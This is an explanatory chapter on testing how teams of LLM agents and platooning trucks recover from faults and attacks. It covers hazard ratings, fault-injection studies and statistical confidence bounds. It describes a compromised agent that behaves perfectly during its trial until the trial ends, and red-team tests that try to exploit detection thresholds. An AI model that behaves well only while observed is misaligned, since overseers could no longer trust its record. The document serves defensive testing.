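The rule for readmitting a member should be stricter than the rule for removing it, as with a truck's return to a higher driving mode. In the earlier example, the invoice team stops using the reader when the chance that it is compromised reaches 0.25%. If the team readmitted it at 0.24%, one more doubtful record could make the team remove it again. Each switch requires another handover, which could lead to lost records and double payments. A return threshold of 0.05% would prevent most of this switching but require some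 extra manual work.

During its trial, the reader could process the same invoices as its replacement while the team uses only the replacement's records. By a common statistical rule, if $n$ records contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. The reader got three of 40 account numbers wrong, or 7.5%. It would need 300 correct records in a row to show that its error rate is now below about 1%.

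This works for a defect, but an attacker who knows about the trial can behave perfectly until it ends. That makes $d$ zero in the formula, so the chance that the member is compromised stays the same however long the trial lasts. Only removing the attacker's access reduces it. The register check on payments should therefore stay in place after the reader returns.

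## Testing whether recovery works

A group of agents may go for months without needing its recovery methods, so a defect in them can stay hidden until a real fault occurs. The designers therefore have to cause faults on purpose and measure how the group responds.

### What to measure

Suppose the reader agent writes its three wrong account numbers at 9 a.m., and the payer sends $5,000 to one of them at 11 a.m. A check against the register raises the alarm at 4 p.m., and the payment software holds all payments a minute later. The team first mistakenly blames the payer and removes it. By 6 p.m. the team has a sound plan, and by the next evening it has paid all 40 suppliers. The table compares this case with one in which a truck receives false data by radio. All times in the table run from the start of the fault.

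| Measure | Invoice team | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 7 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| Time to a safe state | 7 hours and 1 minute | 14 seconds, when the gap is wide enough for the fallback |
| Time to a working plan | 9 hours | 10 minutes, when the platoon has re-formed without the faulty truck |
| Work lost | 40 invoices to read again | 10 minutes of fuel savings |
| Harm before containment | $5,000 sent to an attacker | None, with a smallest distance of 12 metres |
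| Sound members wrongly excluded | The payer | None |
| Success of the repaired plan | All 40 suppliers paid | The remaining trucks arrive |

Most tests of agents report only the final outcome, shown here in the last row. By that measure, this team did as well as one that caught the error at 9:01 and lost nothing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between LLM agents and traced the effects. Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 1,457 succeeded even though the fault had disturbed the team's work.

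A single score can also make a system that does nothing look effective. For example, Cintra counts an attack as blocked even when the user gets no answer.

An average can also hide rare but slow detections. If a truck detects a fault in 0.2 seconds in 99 runs and in 20 seconds in one run, the average is about 0.4 seconds, which sounds safe. Testers should also report the slowest runs and count those in which no truck detected the fault.

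These times are hard to measure after a natural fault, because often nobody knows when it began. Testers know exactly when a fault began if they caused it themselves.

### How vehicle engineers rate hazards

Nobody can test every fault in every situation, so vehicle engineers first work out which faults could do the most harm. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has them rate each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation on three scales:

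- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** describes how common the driving situation is, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (almost every drive, or more than 10% of driving time).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm).

The standard then gives a table of safety levels, which can be reproduced by adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. When a rating is doubtful, engineers choose the higher class.

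Pezzano and colleagues used this method on the two ENSEMBLE designs. In one case for the driverless design, a following truck travelling at 80 to 90 km/h on a motorway receives the wrong path from the truck ahead. It can still sense the lanes and the traffic, but it may leave the platoon's path or brake fully without reason.

1. A collision at that speed could kill, so the severity is S3.
2. The platoon spends more than 10% of its time driving on motorways, so the exposure is E4.
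3. The driver behind doesn't expect the truck to brake and may have to swerve, so the controllability is C3.

The ratings for wrong path data add up to 10, which means level D. Missing path data is rated lower because, in its worst case, the path disappears during a lane change, which takes up only 1% to 10% of driving time (E3), and at least 90% of the drivers nearby could avoid harm (C2). With S3 for severity, the sum is 8, or level B, so missing data requires less strict engineering than wrong data.

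The team used the rating to set a safety goal of avoiding collisions caused by an incorrect path. To meet this goal, the team required the follower to check the path independently and each truck to send its path in real time, accurate to 10 centimetres.

Only two of the 43 cases for the supervised design were safety-critical, both because of needless braking. The remedies for the road demonstration were a warning on the back of the trucks and a test vehicle behind them. The 208 driverless cases led to 16 safety goals, with ten at level D, four at B and two at A.

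### What a hazard analysis cannot show

The supervised design's count is low partly because of an assumption about emergency braking. In one case, the truck ahead brakes at 5 m/s² from 90 km/h and the follower doesn't brake, so the trucks would collide with a speed difference of 66 km/h. The analysis rates this case S0 (no injuries) because it assumes that the follower's automatic emergency braking will always prevent the collision.

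Without that assumption, the driver has to stop the truck. With a time gap of 1.4 seconds and a response time of 1.8 seconds, the driver would need to brake at more than 5 m/s², and some trucks can't brake harder than 5 m/s². Counting this as uncontrollable gives S3, E2 (because hard braking is rare) and C3, a total of 8, which would move the case from no rating to level B.

*Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021), an American study, gives a very different assessment of the same component. It combined ISO 26262 ratings with fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. It identified a failure of the collision mitigation system, which keeps the trucks at a safe distance, as the most safety-critical design element. The two results are compatible because the European team asked what happens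 if platooning fails and emergency braking works, while the American team also asked what happens if the braking system fails.

The ENSEMBLE analysis considers only one independent malfunction at a time, so it provides little evidence about a second fault during recovery. It also leaves out how often each part fails.

The method handles attacks poorly because exposure measures how often a situation arises by chance, and an attacker can wait for a rare one. For example, the small share of driving time spent changing lanes hardly matters if somebody deliberately cuts off the path during a lane change.

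Above all, a hazard analysis sets requirements without showing that a truck meets them. For that, engineers have to cause the faults and watch.

### Causing faults in teams of agents

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this for three teams of LLM agents. MetaGPT wrote code in a sequence of roles. Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and its judge agent sent wrong answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents shopped on a simulated website. Each team ran on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3.

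The researchers inserted 15 types of fault by changing the agents' instructions, rewriting their outputs or redirecting their messages. The main score covers only the tasks the team solved without a fault, and is the share of those tasks it still solved with a fault inserted.

| Group | Fault types | Tasks still solved |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unworkable plan, missing key information | MetaGPT as low as 44%, Table-Critic over 89% |
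| Memory | Lost memory, text too long for the model | MetaGPT over 90%, Camel about 67% |
| Reasoning | Invented facts | MetaGPT 23% to 45% |
| Tool use | Wrong tool, wrong values, wrong format | Over 90% for wrong values and formats, but lower in Camel |
| Roles | Blurred role, blind trust in another agent | Blurred role: MetaGPT 24% to 32%, Table-Critic 79% to 91%. Blind trust: MetaGPT 0%, Table-Critic 6% to 71% |
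| User's instructions | Contradictory, vague | MetaGPT at most 14%, Table-Critic 17% to 41% |
| Messages | Loops, floods of duplicates, wrong recipients | MetaGPT over 93%, not tested in the others |

The teams recovered well when a tool returned an error or a fixed rule could filter out the fault. MetaGPT's software, for example, removes duplicate messages before any agent reads them. The teams did much worse when the false content looked normal. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar difference in agents that use tools. These agents averaged 9.2 out of 10 when a tool failed to run properly and 4.8 when it returned poor data.

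Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept everything another agent wrote, then put errors into that agent's work. Surprisingly, the team solved 71% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, because DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, often ignored the corrupted instruction. A company that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its recovery tests, even if the new model does better on ordinary tasks.

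Jia and colleagues also measured how often a team responded to a fault and how often it corrected the immediate error. For the tool faults, the teams corrected every error they responded to, but in the worst case only a little over 61% of those tasks succeeded. Some of that loss may be lasting damage from the fault, and some may be chance, since each task ran only once per condition and an agent can fail on a second attempt at a task it has just solved. A second run without a fault would have shown how much of the loss was due to chance.

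The response measure is hard to interpret as evidence of detection because it is 100% for blind trust, even in teams that accepted the false information and solved nothing. The tests also do not measure delay or harm.

The scores for vague instructions have a different problem. If the user asks for data to be organised "appropriately" when the task calls for sorting by revenue, the best response is to ask what the user wants. An agent that can't ask has to guess, and a wrong guess counts as a failed recovery.

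### Why the position of a fault matters

Zhou and colleagues found that the same fault can be harmless at one point in a run but make the run fail at another. They disrupted messages at three points: when an agent requested an action, when a result came back, and when an agent passed its evidence to the agent making the final decision.

Flat teams, in which agents had other routes to the information, completed 53.0% of tasks under faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the last fault point, where the evidence message never arrived and the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others. At the two earlier fault points, the structures differed by less than one percentage point, so a test limited to those would have shown almost no difference between them.

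This ranking differs from that of Huang and colleagues, who found that hierarchical teams coped best with faulty agents. The kinds of fault differ, but both results make sense if a team's protection comes from having a second source of the same information, which a hierarchy may or may not provide.

Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing.

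### Few tests cover rollback

There is much less research on undoing an agent's errors. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues surveyed, 27 (6%) include any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored data. The 27 works cover three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, reversing a partly finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last is the most important for the invoice team and, according to the survey, the rarest.

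The benchmarks discussed for agents that take consequential actions check whether an action was right, but don't score whether the agent could trace and undo a wrong one. A company that relies on rollback will probably have to measure for itself how often rollback works, how much good work it discards and how long it takes.

### A test procedure

Each stage below tests something the earlier ones can miss. The invoice team should use a simulated bank throughout, and the trucks should start in simulation and then move to a closed track.

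1. **Run the group without faults.** Repeat each task several times to find the normal success rate and the number of false alarms. Use the same test software as in the later stages, because it could cause delays or errors of its own. Zhou and colleagues sent the messages of their fault-free runs through the same interceptor, which passed them on unchanged.
2. **Cause one fault at a time.** Cover crashes, omissions and wrong values, and where the group's structure allows it, different messages to different members. Include faults that disappear on a retry and faults that persist, a distinction that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) records for every fault. Failures from earlier trials are also worth replaying, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests.
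3. **Move the fault to the worst moment.** For the payer, that is just after the bank accepts a payment and before the payer records it. For a truck, it is just before the leader brakes hard, while the gap is still short.
4. **Add an adversary that adapts.** Give a team of testers the detection thresholds, the list of failure reasons and the repair rules, and let them try again after each attempt. Their goals should include getting a sound member excluded and using up the repair budget, as well as stealing money.
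5. **Cause a second fault during recovery.** Make the replacement agent fail, or cut off the register while the team is checking accounts. On the test track, make the radar fail while a truck is dropping back.

In the second stage, the testers must confirm that each fault took place. If a run ends before the targeted message is sent, the group never faced the fault, so counting the run as a success would inflate the score. Zhou and colleagues compared the original message with the delivered one and excluded runs in which the fault never occurred.

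The fault rate also needs a clear definition. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* applies it to each step that uses a tool. At a rate of 30%, a task with one such step has a 30% chance of a fault, but a task with five has an 83% chance of at least one. Treating both tasks as equally exposed to faults would make longer tasks look harder to recover than they are.

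Injecting faults at random times is a poor substitute for the third stage. If a payment run takes 60 seconds and the dangerous interval lasts 0.3 seconds, a randomly timed fault hits that interval in an average of one run in 200. A test of 100 runs therefore has a 61% chance of never hitting it.

The fifth stage can't cover every combination, because 15 fault types make 225 ordered pairs, and the timing of each pair can also vary. The testers can start with the parts that recovery depends on, such as the radar, the register, the stored checkpoints and the orchestrator. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* generates its faults from a fixed seed that also depends on the recovery attempt. A retry can therefore meet a new fault, and the testers can still reproduce the run.

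### How much 100 successful trials prove

Suppose a truck changes safely to its fallback mode in 100 trials out of 100. By the $3/n$ rule from the reader's trial period, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true failure rate is $p$. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

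$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 trials, this gives 2.95%. If 1,000 trucks each lose their radio link once a month, a 3% failure rate would mean 360 failed fallbacks a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Repeated trials are often less independent than they look. Ten invoices tested ten times each also make 100 trials, but if the agents always handle the same invoice in the same way, there are only ten independent results and the upper limit is 26%.

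Pooling results across fault types can also hide a weakness. If a test runs 100 trials for each of 15 fault types and none of the 1,500 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.2% for that mix of faults but still 3% for any one type. One type may be far more common on the road than in the test.

The formula also doesn't account for an attacker who searches for situations where recovery fails. If recovery fails in one situation out of 1,000, then 100 random trials have less than a 10% chance of finding it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

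The 3% figure also doesn't apply to faults that nobody tested. A truck that drops back safely after 100 radio failures may still follow a false speed report that arrives on time.
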